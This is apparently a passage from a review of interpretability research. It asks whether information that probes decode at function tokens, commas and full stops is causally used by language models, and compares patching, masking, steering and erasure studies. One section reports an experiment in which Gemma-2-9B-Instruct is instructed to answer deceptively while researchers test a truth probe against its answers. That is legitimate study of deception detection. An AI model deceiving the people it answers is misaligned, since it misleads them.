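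Chauhan and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by swapping vectors between two puzzles. Suppose the first puzzle begins "Dave is nice." and the second begins "Ben is purple." They replaced the vector at the first puzzle's first full stop with the vector from the second puzzle's first full stop, then asked "Is Ben purple?" Neither "Ben" nor "purple" appears in the first puzzle's facts, so if the model answers as it would for the second puzzle, it must have got the fact from the full stop.

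In DeepSeek, the share of such answers was just above 20% at most layers and rose to about 60% at layer 4. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while Gemma showed almost no effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect at about the same layer where swapping its full stop had the most effect. This fits the model moving information from the sentence to its full stop, where later tokens then read it. Layer 4 is fairly close to the middle of GPT-2 but early in DeepSeek. Fine-tuning is still a concern, but the risk of giving the model an unfamiliar input is much smaller, because the replacement is an ordinary vector for a full stop.

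### What the vector at a full stop contains

A full stop would be a convenient place for a model to store information about a whole sentence, because it is the first position that can attend to all of it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the sentence the full stop's vector contains in seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. They trained a separate six-layer Transformer to write out the preceding sentence from that vector at a single layer. They did this for the first and last layers and three in between, about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model.

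The decoder's answer counted as correct only if every word was right and in the right order. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it was correct every time at all five depths in all seven models. It usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns right, and more than 50% of sentences with more varied grammar.

These results avoid two weaknesses of LLM-Microscope's scores. They come from individual layers, so they show that the context is present in the middle layers. The decoder also could not have guessed the sentences, because the subject and object could be any of 80 occupations and the verb could be any of 16.

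McCoy and colleagues then asked how one vector can store the order of the words as well as the words themselves. Adding up one vector per word would give "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" the same total. They therefore tried to approximate the full stop's vector with a formula that pairs each word with its position:

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a learned vector for a word and $r_i$ is a learned vector for its role, such as "subject" or "third word". The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, a table of every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. The matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size. Suppose "spy" is $(1,2)$, "poet" is $(2,1)$, "subject" is $(1,0)$ and "object" is $(0,1)$. Then, leaving out the verb,

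$$\text{spy helped poet: }\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{poet helped spy: }\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different totals. McCoy and colleagues replaced the real vectors with ones computed using this formula, and the decoder still reconstructed the simple sentences perfectly. It reconstructed the complex sentences better than it had from the real vectors. Roles based on a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence worked much better than roles based on the word's grammatical function, so the full stops seem to store mainly the order of the words.

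As McCoy and colleagues point out, this part of the study does not show that the language models use what the full stops contain, because a separate model decodes the vectors. In a further experiment, they replaced the vectors of the whole input in GPT-OSS-20B with approximations of this kind and had that model produce the answer. This tests the language model itself, but it changes all the input vectors at once, so it does not isolate the effect of full stops or determiners.

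### Sentiment at commas

The most specific evidence that models use this context comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They looked for one direction in a model's vectors that separates positive from negative text. One method subtracts the average vector at negative adjectives, such as "horrible", from the average at positive ones, such as "incredible". Four other methods gave similar directions.

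To test whether models use this direction, researchers took pairs of film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and patched one phrase's vectors into the other's, changing only the component along the direction. At the best layer of Pythia-1.4B, this reversed the model's judgment of the review in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The effect was usually strongest near the middle of the model.

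They then removed the sentiment direction while models classified film reviews. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. For a model that gets 90% right where guessing gives 50%, accuracy would fall to about 60% in the first case and about 76% in the second.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so any sentiment the experimenters removed there must have come from the surrounding words. The text stayed grammatical and kept its commas, and words such as "horrible" kept their sentiment, but the models did much worse. They evidently use sentiment stored at the commas in part, instead of always taking it from the original words. Removing a direction can also remove correlated properties, as Kumar and colleagues showed for probes, but the patching results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect.

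In the same study, Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small chooses a positive or negative next word in prompts like "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". Two heads in layer 7 of 12 write the sentiment into the vector at the last "movie", and heads at the final position read it from there as well as from "great" and "loved". Among the positions between those two words and the final one, attention output mattered only at "movie". The determiner "This", just before "movie", could have taken in the same sentiment, but the model did not appear to rely on it there. So a model can also collect context at a noun, and does not always use the nearest function word. However, this is one template in one small model, and patching one position at a time can miss information that several positions share.

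### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, make a much broader claim about articles, prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation together. Their function token hypothesis is that, when a model is in use, these tokens "activate the most predictive features from context and govern next token prediction", a process they call memory retrieval. Features are, roughly, the separate properties that a model represents. The second half of the hypothesis is that, during training, learning to predict the content words that follow function tokens increases the number of features a model has, which they call memory consolidation.

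They report that a small number of function tokens activate most of a model's features, and that errors in predicting the content word after a function token make up most of the training loss. The second finding fits the idea that a model needs a lot of context at "the" because the next word is hard to predict. The first is harder to interpret because frequency alone could produce much of the pattern. A word that occurs in thousands of different contexts has more chances to activate different features than a rare noun does.

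The first half of the hypothesis is that the model uses the context held at a function token to predict the next word, such as "table" after "the". This does not imply that the model also uses the context held at "the" when it processes later tokens, which would be a separate use of the same vector.

### Replacing articles and adding attention

In the preprint *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) extend the hypothesis to later tokens. They suggest that function tokens act as a chain of relays, each passing context on over a limited distance. In their main test, they picked a content word for the model to predict and replaced every article within some distance before it with a line break. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content tokens. They repeated this for 20 or 21 distances between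 5 and 105 tokens, and also for prepositions and punctuation.

The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct word, and in brackets the share of distances at which replacing function tokens did more harm than the control:

| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −0.022 (35%) | −0.020 (38%) | −0.054 (10%) |
| Prepositions | −0.028 (35%) | −0.012 (0%) | −0.088 (76%) |
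| Punctuation | −0.009 (0%) | −0.009 (5%) | −0.026 (0%) |

Losing the articles made the next content word less likely, but at most distances no more so than losing random content tokens. The only clear exception is prepositions in OPT-1.3B. When Dangal and Shakya repeated the experiment with identical settings, the average effects differed by up to a factor of two, and none of the Llama results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

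The experimenters take the result for OPT as support for the relay idea because the loss from replacing prepositions grows relative to the control with distance. At 5 tokens, replacing prepositions caused a loss of 0.064, compared with 0.126 for the control. At 50 tokens, the losses were 0.094 and 0.063. The design alone may produce this pattern. A window of 50 tokens includes the last 5, so the nearest prepositions were always replaced, whereas the random content tokens in a longer window are on average further from the target and matter less. About two thirds of the largest loss from replacing prepositions occurs within 5 tokens. The same bias would make articles look more important than they are, but they still did not stand out.

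Like deletion, this test changes the text, so it cannot separate the word "the" from the context in its vector. Dangal and Shakya's other main experiment leaves the text alone and makes the model attend more to function tokens. They add a constant to the attention score of every function token before the softmax:

$$A'(q,j)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B(j)\right)[q,j]$$

Here $B(j)$ is $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function token and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=2$, the largest value tested, a function token's weight grows by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$ relative to a non-function token's. If models used function tokens as relays but gave them too little attention, this increase should help.

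It did not help GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, but this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

The null result is weaker evidence than this suggests. If the heads already get enough information from "the", more attention would add nothing, even if the model depends on that information. The change also affects every head and layer, including heads that are useful because they attend to other tokens. Dangal and Shakya confirmed a shift in attention of 16% to 24%, but only for tokens five positions back. The two explanations are also not really alternatives, because the vector at "the" can affect later positions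 in these models only through attention. Experimenters have to take attention away from function tokens to find out whether a model needs what it reads from them.

### Masking function words in trained models

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, removed the context held at function words. They trained GPT-2 Small models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They excluded pairs that depend on a function word, such as those that test whether a determiner agrees with its noun. A model trained on normal English was correct on 72.7% of the remaining pairs.

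They then compared two ways of removing function words at test time. They either deleted the words from the sentences or masked them, which left the words in place but prevented the model from attending to or from them. A masked "the" cannot take in context from earlier words or pass information to later ones.

Overall, deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did. In models trained on normal English, masking caused a statistically significant loss, but its effect varied more between training runs than that of deletion. Yang and colleagues infer that the positions of function words help the model even when their vectors do not. Since masking keeps the model from using those vectors when it processes later words, the extra damage from deletion must come from something else, such as word sequences that are rare in normal text. The same may be true of Razzhigaev and colleagues' deletion tests,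 although their models and tasks were quite different.

The loss from masking is the closest thing here to direct evidence that models use the vectors of determiners, but determiners may account for little of that loss, because Yang and colleagues masked them together with prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs such as "is". Masking also hides the identity of each masked word from later tokens, which may need to know that a "the" came before them without needing any of the context in its vector.

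Another of their experiments suggests that the specific determiner a model sees matters little. They trained models on text in which a single word stood for all determiners, another for all prepositions, and so on. These models still scored 70.9%, only 1.8 points below the normal ones, while models trained without function words scored 60.7%. This result is about learning grammar, though, and a model could still store context at the single word that replaced "the" and "a".

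### Whether "the" serves the next word or later tokens

Masking also disrupts both the use of a word's vector to predict the next word and its use as a source of information for later words. A model scores a sentence by predicting each word from the ones before it, so if "the" cannot attend to earlier words, the model predicts its noun poorly. That alone could lower accuracy on BLiMP, even if no later word used information from "the".

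Wu and colleagues' experiments with myopic training suggest that in a small GPT-2 model, later tokens mostly use information that an earlier position computed for its own prediction or as a by-product. The experiments averaged over all tokens, so they don't show whether this holds for function words and punctuation in particular.

If this holds for "the", any context that later tokens read there is probably context that also helps predict the next word. Sentiment often would help. After "I hated this film, it was the", the next word is more likely to be "worst" than "best", so moving sentiment information to "the" improves that prediction, and later tokens could then read it there too. The subject's grammatical number hardly helps predict the word after "the", so if a probe finds it there, circuit sharing is a more likely explanation than preparation for the verb.

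A model could still prepare a good deal of information at "the" without much effect on the average loss, because "the" is only one of many token types. Larger models, where myopic training hurts performance more, may also prepare more.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that on easy tasks such as naming capitals, the top layers no longer need the vectors of earlier tokens. On such tasks, any context that "the" still gains in those layers can only help predict the token right after it. In the middle layers, its vector can both help make that prediction and supply context to later tokens, so finding context there does not show which use it serves.

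Experimenters could separate them by splitting the masking test in two. They would first stop later words from attending to "the", while still letting "the" attend to earlier words. This would leave the prediction of the next word intact, so any loss on later words would come from losing access to "the". They would then let later words attend to "the" again, but with keys and values taken from a sentence that has the same words at that point and a different earlier context. This would keep the word's identity and change only the context that later tokens read from it. Amirzadeh and colleagues have replaced value vectors in this way for words that reveal a person's gender. As with erasure, the test would have to cover several positions at once.

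## Where decodability and use come apart

The split masking test might find that later words do not need the context held at "the", even though a probe recovers it easily. This mismatch could have several causes, some of which are consistent with the model using that context. Recent studies have found such mismatches, as well as vectors that change a model's answer although a probe recovers little from them. Most of these studies do not look at determiners, but the possible causes are the same for any token.

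### Good probes and failed interventions

A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state an observer can't see. At each step the state produces a visible symbol and may then change. For example, the state could be the weather outside, and the symbol whether someone comes in with an umbrella. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the belief, which is the probability of each state given all the symbols so far.

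In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained language models long sequences of such symbols and trained linear probes to recover the belief from the vector at the latest symbol. They took 1,024 pairs of sequences that point to different states, ran the model on one sequence and patched in information from the other. Each patch replaced the whole vector, replaced only its component in the eight directions of greatest variation, or made the smallest change that would switch the probe's answer. A patch succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the other sequence's belief.

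In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, all three patches generally worked. The exception was layers 0 to 2 for a process whose state changes slowly and whose symbols are unreliable, where even replacing the whole vector failed although the probe was already accurate. Later layers can probably recompute the belief from the earlier symbols, which the patch left unchanged.

In OLMo-2-1B, a probe again recovered the belief well, but no patch worked. Dai and colleagues score each patch by comparing the patched output with the prediction that the second belief implies, not with the model's own prediction for the second sequence. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer must produce the model's own prediction for that sequence. If even that patch fails, OLMo's normal predictions don't match what the belief implies either, which fits its poor results on the task. The belief then seems to be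 decodable but unused, and one could see this from the model's ordinary predictions without any patching.

People who have lost money tend to take more risks before the loss is final, for example while they still hold shares that have fallen, and fewer afterwards. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, encodes whether a loss is final and uses that information when selecting a bet.

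In one experiment, researchers took the average vector at layer 18 for prompts with closed outcomes and subtracted the average for matching prompts with open ones. Along this direction, the closed version of a prompt scored higher than the open version in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of the 324 pairs that asked the model for a choice. The researchers then added multiples of the direction to the last token's vector while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both the wager and the risk level at every strength. The average wager rose slightly in both cases, by about 12 francs when they shifted the vector towards "open" and by 7 to 15 francs when they shifted it towards "closed".

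The edit may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that it wasn't, because a push in the opposite direction should then at least have reversed the effect, but a push that is too weak would do nothing in either direction. When they asked the model directly whether an outcome was open or closed, pushing towards "closed" raised the share of "closed" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Accuracy was about 52% even without the push, so the model may not connect the signal to its answers at all, and this check cannot establish that the edit was strong enough to work. The edit also changed only one position at one layer, and the model could still read the outcome from the earlier words.

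### A vector that matters although a probe recovers little

A vision Transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a token called CLS and computes its answer from that token's last vector. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision Transformer to count up to ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy.

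One experiment compared an image of two shapes with the same image after removing one of them. The remaining shape looks the same in both images, so its token starts with the same vector. In the middle layers, patching this token's vector from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes recovered the count poorly from the shapes' tokens in those layers. In the last layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy on these tokens, but patching them no longer had any effect. At the CLS token, the probes reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching changed the answer only in the final layers.

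Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. They suggest that the middle layers still read from the shapes' tokens and write the result into CLS. Patching CLS at that stage has little effect because later layers add more information to it. By the last layers, CLS already contains the necessary information, so the shapes' tokens no longer matter.

Patching the remaining shape's vector changes the count, so that vector must contain information about the rest of the image that some probe could detect. The linear probe may have failed because its task was to predict the exact count from one to ten, while patching requires only that the vector differ between two particular images.

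Further patches support this reading. Huang and Chang took a rectangle's vector from the model's run on an image of four shapes and inserted it into a run on an image of the rectangle alone. At layers 6 to 8 (counting from zero), the model's answer rose from 1 to 2 but not to 4. The vector may carry a partial signal, such as the presence of another shape, rather than the total. A probe trained to detect that signal could succeed where the counting probe fails.

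### Features that the probe and the model share

A single probe direction can combine information the model uses with information it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which has 42 layers. They instructed the model to give deceptive answers about whether factual statements were true or false. They started with an existing linear probe for truth, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

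To split up this direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each vector as a sum of a few active features from a large set, here 16,384. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$ and the activation $f_i$, then the vector and the probe's score are approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad w^{\top} r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top} d_i)$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, which is the size of $w^{\top} d_i$. They also ranked them by gradient, meaning how much a small change in $f_i$ changes the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features and 12 of the top 100 were on both lists.

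They then removed features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the vector. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13.0% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6.1%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. The probe's own score changed much more when they removed the probe-only features. On statements they had not used for the rankings, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%, and random features stayed at 1.0%. So the probe-only features also affect the model's answers, but less than the shared ones do.

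The shared features owe their place partly to the gradient ranking, so one would expect them to affect the output. But gradients alone were a poor guide, as the averages over five runs with 16 features each show:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
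| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 1 and an activation of 3 adds 3. Removing features chosen by how much they add to the score changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. In this case, the probe had found information that the model uses, but ranking features by alignment alone missed much of it.

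In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and Tiwari and colleagues also take this consistency as a sign of causal control. The comparison with random features is better evidence. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most random changes would also have been from "True" to "False".

### Steering in different layers and at different stages of training

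Li and Subramani's 25-model study also includes steering, which means adding a direction to a vector to change what it encodes. For example, to turn "jumped" into "jumping" inside a model, they added a multiple of the difference between the two forms' average vectors. Steering at moderate strengths worked in most models. But they found it less effective in middle layers where nearly all the variation lies in a few directions, as in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, even though probe accuracy stayed high there.

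A property can be easy to decode but hard to edit, though this test measured the effect of editing on a probe, not on the model's output. The effect may be weaker because these vectors contain very large numbers, so the difference between the averages could consist mostly of numbers unrelated to inflection.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measures use by the model's output. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training on four kinds of controlled question. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, a probe recovered the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The largest model's answers were near chance early in training, with an AUROC of 0.524, and reached 0.909 by the end.

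Xun then pushed the vectors along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of pushing them in random directions. The difference was not significant in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. At this threshold, about two of the 48 results would be significant by chance.

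Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects the output. The results support early readability better than a later effect on the output, because steering was still not significant in any model at the end of training, so no stage was identified at which the direction begins to matter. The probes' success at step 1,000 may also come from surface features of the prompts. Xun tried several steering strengths and found no effect at any of them in the null cases, but the largest effect at the standard strength, 0.016, was smaller than the estimated noise in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033), so an effect of that size would have been hard to detect in those models.

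*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), reports much larger effects in the same family of models. A prompt lists six names, each with a task, and after some distracting text asks for the task of one of them. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the researchers pushed its vector away from that answer and towards either the correct one or the one a probe had decoded. The push was half as long as the vector itself, whereas Xun's standard push had a fixed length of 1. These are the shares of errors that each push corrected:

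| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

Pushes towards the correct answer already worked at step 8,000. Pushes towards the probe's answer gained most of their effect after that step, but this may be mainly because the probe picked the right target more often. In Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of push became much more effective after step 8,000, so the model's sensitivity to steering may have changed as well. In a second implementation on Pythia-1.4B, there was no detectable difference between when the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy began to rise. The evidence that information becomes readable first and influential later is therefore mixed.

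Ravulapalli and Chadha note that their corrections do not prove that the unmodified model uses the same direction. A large enough correction may act through a pathway that ordinary text never activates, as in the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described.

### What can cause a mismatch

The probe may be detecting a correlate of the property. In a hidden Markov process, how often each symbol follows the current one depends almost entirely on the current symbol, so a vector that identifies its own token also reveals these frequencies. Dai and colleagues could decode them from Qwen in both kinds of process they compared. Patches aimed at these frequencies had almost no effect when good predictions required a longer history, but worked almost as well as patching the belief when the latest symbol nearly determined the state. An experimenter can check for a correlate by testing the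 probe on texts where the property and the suspected correlate disagree. A probe that detects the correlate will give the wrong answer on these texts. If decodability and use differ for another reason, the probe will still follow the property.

The information may instead arrive after later tokens have attended to that position. In that case, replacing the vector has an effect only below a certain layer, as with the shapes' tokens in the counting model. Moving the late vector to an earlier layer should restore the effect, as backpatching did for words such as "bank". The model can still use late information for the prediction at that same position, so an experimenter who measures only later words could miss its use.

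Copies of the same information elsewhere can also hide a vector's role. Editing one position then has little effect, even in layers where later tokens still read from it, but editing several positions together has a much larger effect than the separate edits added up. This pattern would not appear if the information were only a correlate of what the model uses, or if it arrived too late for later tokens to read. The copy can also be in another part of the same vector, so that replacing the whole vector changes the output even though editing one direction does not. In its early layers, Qwen may not need a finished copy of the belief, because it can recompute the belief from the earlier symbols.

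The intervention can also be at fault. If the edit is too weak, increasing its strength should produce an effect, while random edits of the same size still do nothing. If the edit is incomplete, a new and preferably nonlinear probe will still recover the original property afterwards. If the edit is destructive, it causes errors in no particular direction, and random edits of the same size often do similar damage. A destructive edit usually makes an unused property look used, as may have happened when Chauhan and colleagues set the vectors at full stops to zero, but it can also hide real use by making every answer equally bad. These checks correspond to the completeness and selectivity that Canby and colleagues measured.

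Several causes could apply at once in Walsh and Barkett's experiment. The direction might encode a broad contrast between open and closed wording, the push might be too weak, and the earlier words might supply the same information. A useful next test would be to replace the whole vector at the last token with the one from the matching prompt. If that changed the bet, the problem would probably be the direction or the strength of the push. If it did not, the researchers could also replace the vectors of the words that describe the outcome.

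### What a failed intervention leaves open

One well-controlled change to some information is enough to show that a model uses it, if the output changes to match. A failed intervention shows only that one kind of edit, at one place, had no effect on one measure of the output. Suppose the logit of "are" is 3 points above that of "is", and editing the vector at "the" reduces that lead to 1. The model still outputs "are", so an experimenter who records only the output word would miss the effect.

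Ravulapalli and Chadha give an extreme example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the model's scores for the two answers are

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_1 = Z-2$$

The second score, $S_1$, is $-2$ for one value of $Z$ and $-1$ for the other. Both are negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z=1$. A probe on the vector could be right every time, but $Z$ can be decoded from the scores just as well. Changing $Z$ inside the model would change the probabilities but never the answer. A probe that succeeds where the model fails therefore doesn't show that the information was lost before the output.

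Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such a loss in 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. A decoder trained on the final vector did not do detectably better than one trained on the scores of the possible answers. But both decoders were right less than 20% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Several kinds of evidence are needed to show convincingly that a model doesn't use information that can be decoded from it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to providing them in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which mainly studies CodeLlama-13B, a model with 40 layers. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes, then reads instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

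The vector at the final "the" encodes where the answer is, and the model uses that information to predict the next word. Probes there detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), but they identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). Tang and colleagues then replaced the vector with one from a second text that listed different objects in a different order. In the middle layers, this could make the model name the objects in its own text that were at the positions of the second text's answer.

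The mismatch between decodability and use concerns removed objects. In an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes detected the jar's removal at both "jar" and "2", and were more accurate at "2". Tang and colleagues used null-space projection to erase this information one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no effect.

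Any of the causes above could explain this failure, but other results narrow them down. The same kind of erasure at the box number did change the answer when the instruction was to put an object into a box, so the method can work at that position. A working copy of the information at "2" is also unlikely, because it should have kept the jar off the list when the researchers erased the information only at "jar".

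Tang and colleagues also tested a prediction of this result without any intervention. If the model relies only on the information at the object's name, it should treat a removed object as gone from every box. They told the model to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3, and then asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the object as gone in 84% of these cases. Erasing the information at the object's name corrected 66% of these failures at the best layer. Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake in 49% of cases, so the larger model may make more use of the box named in the instruction.
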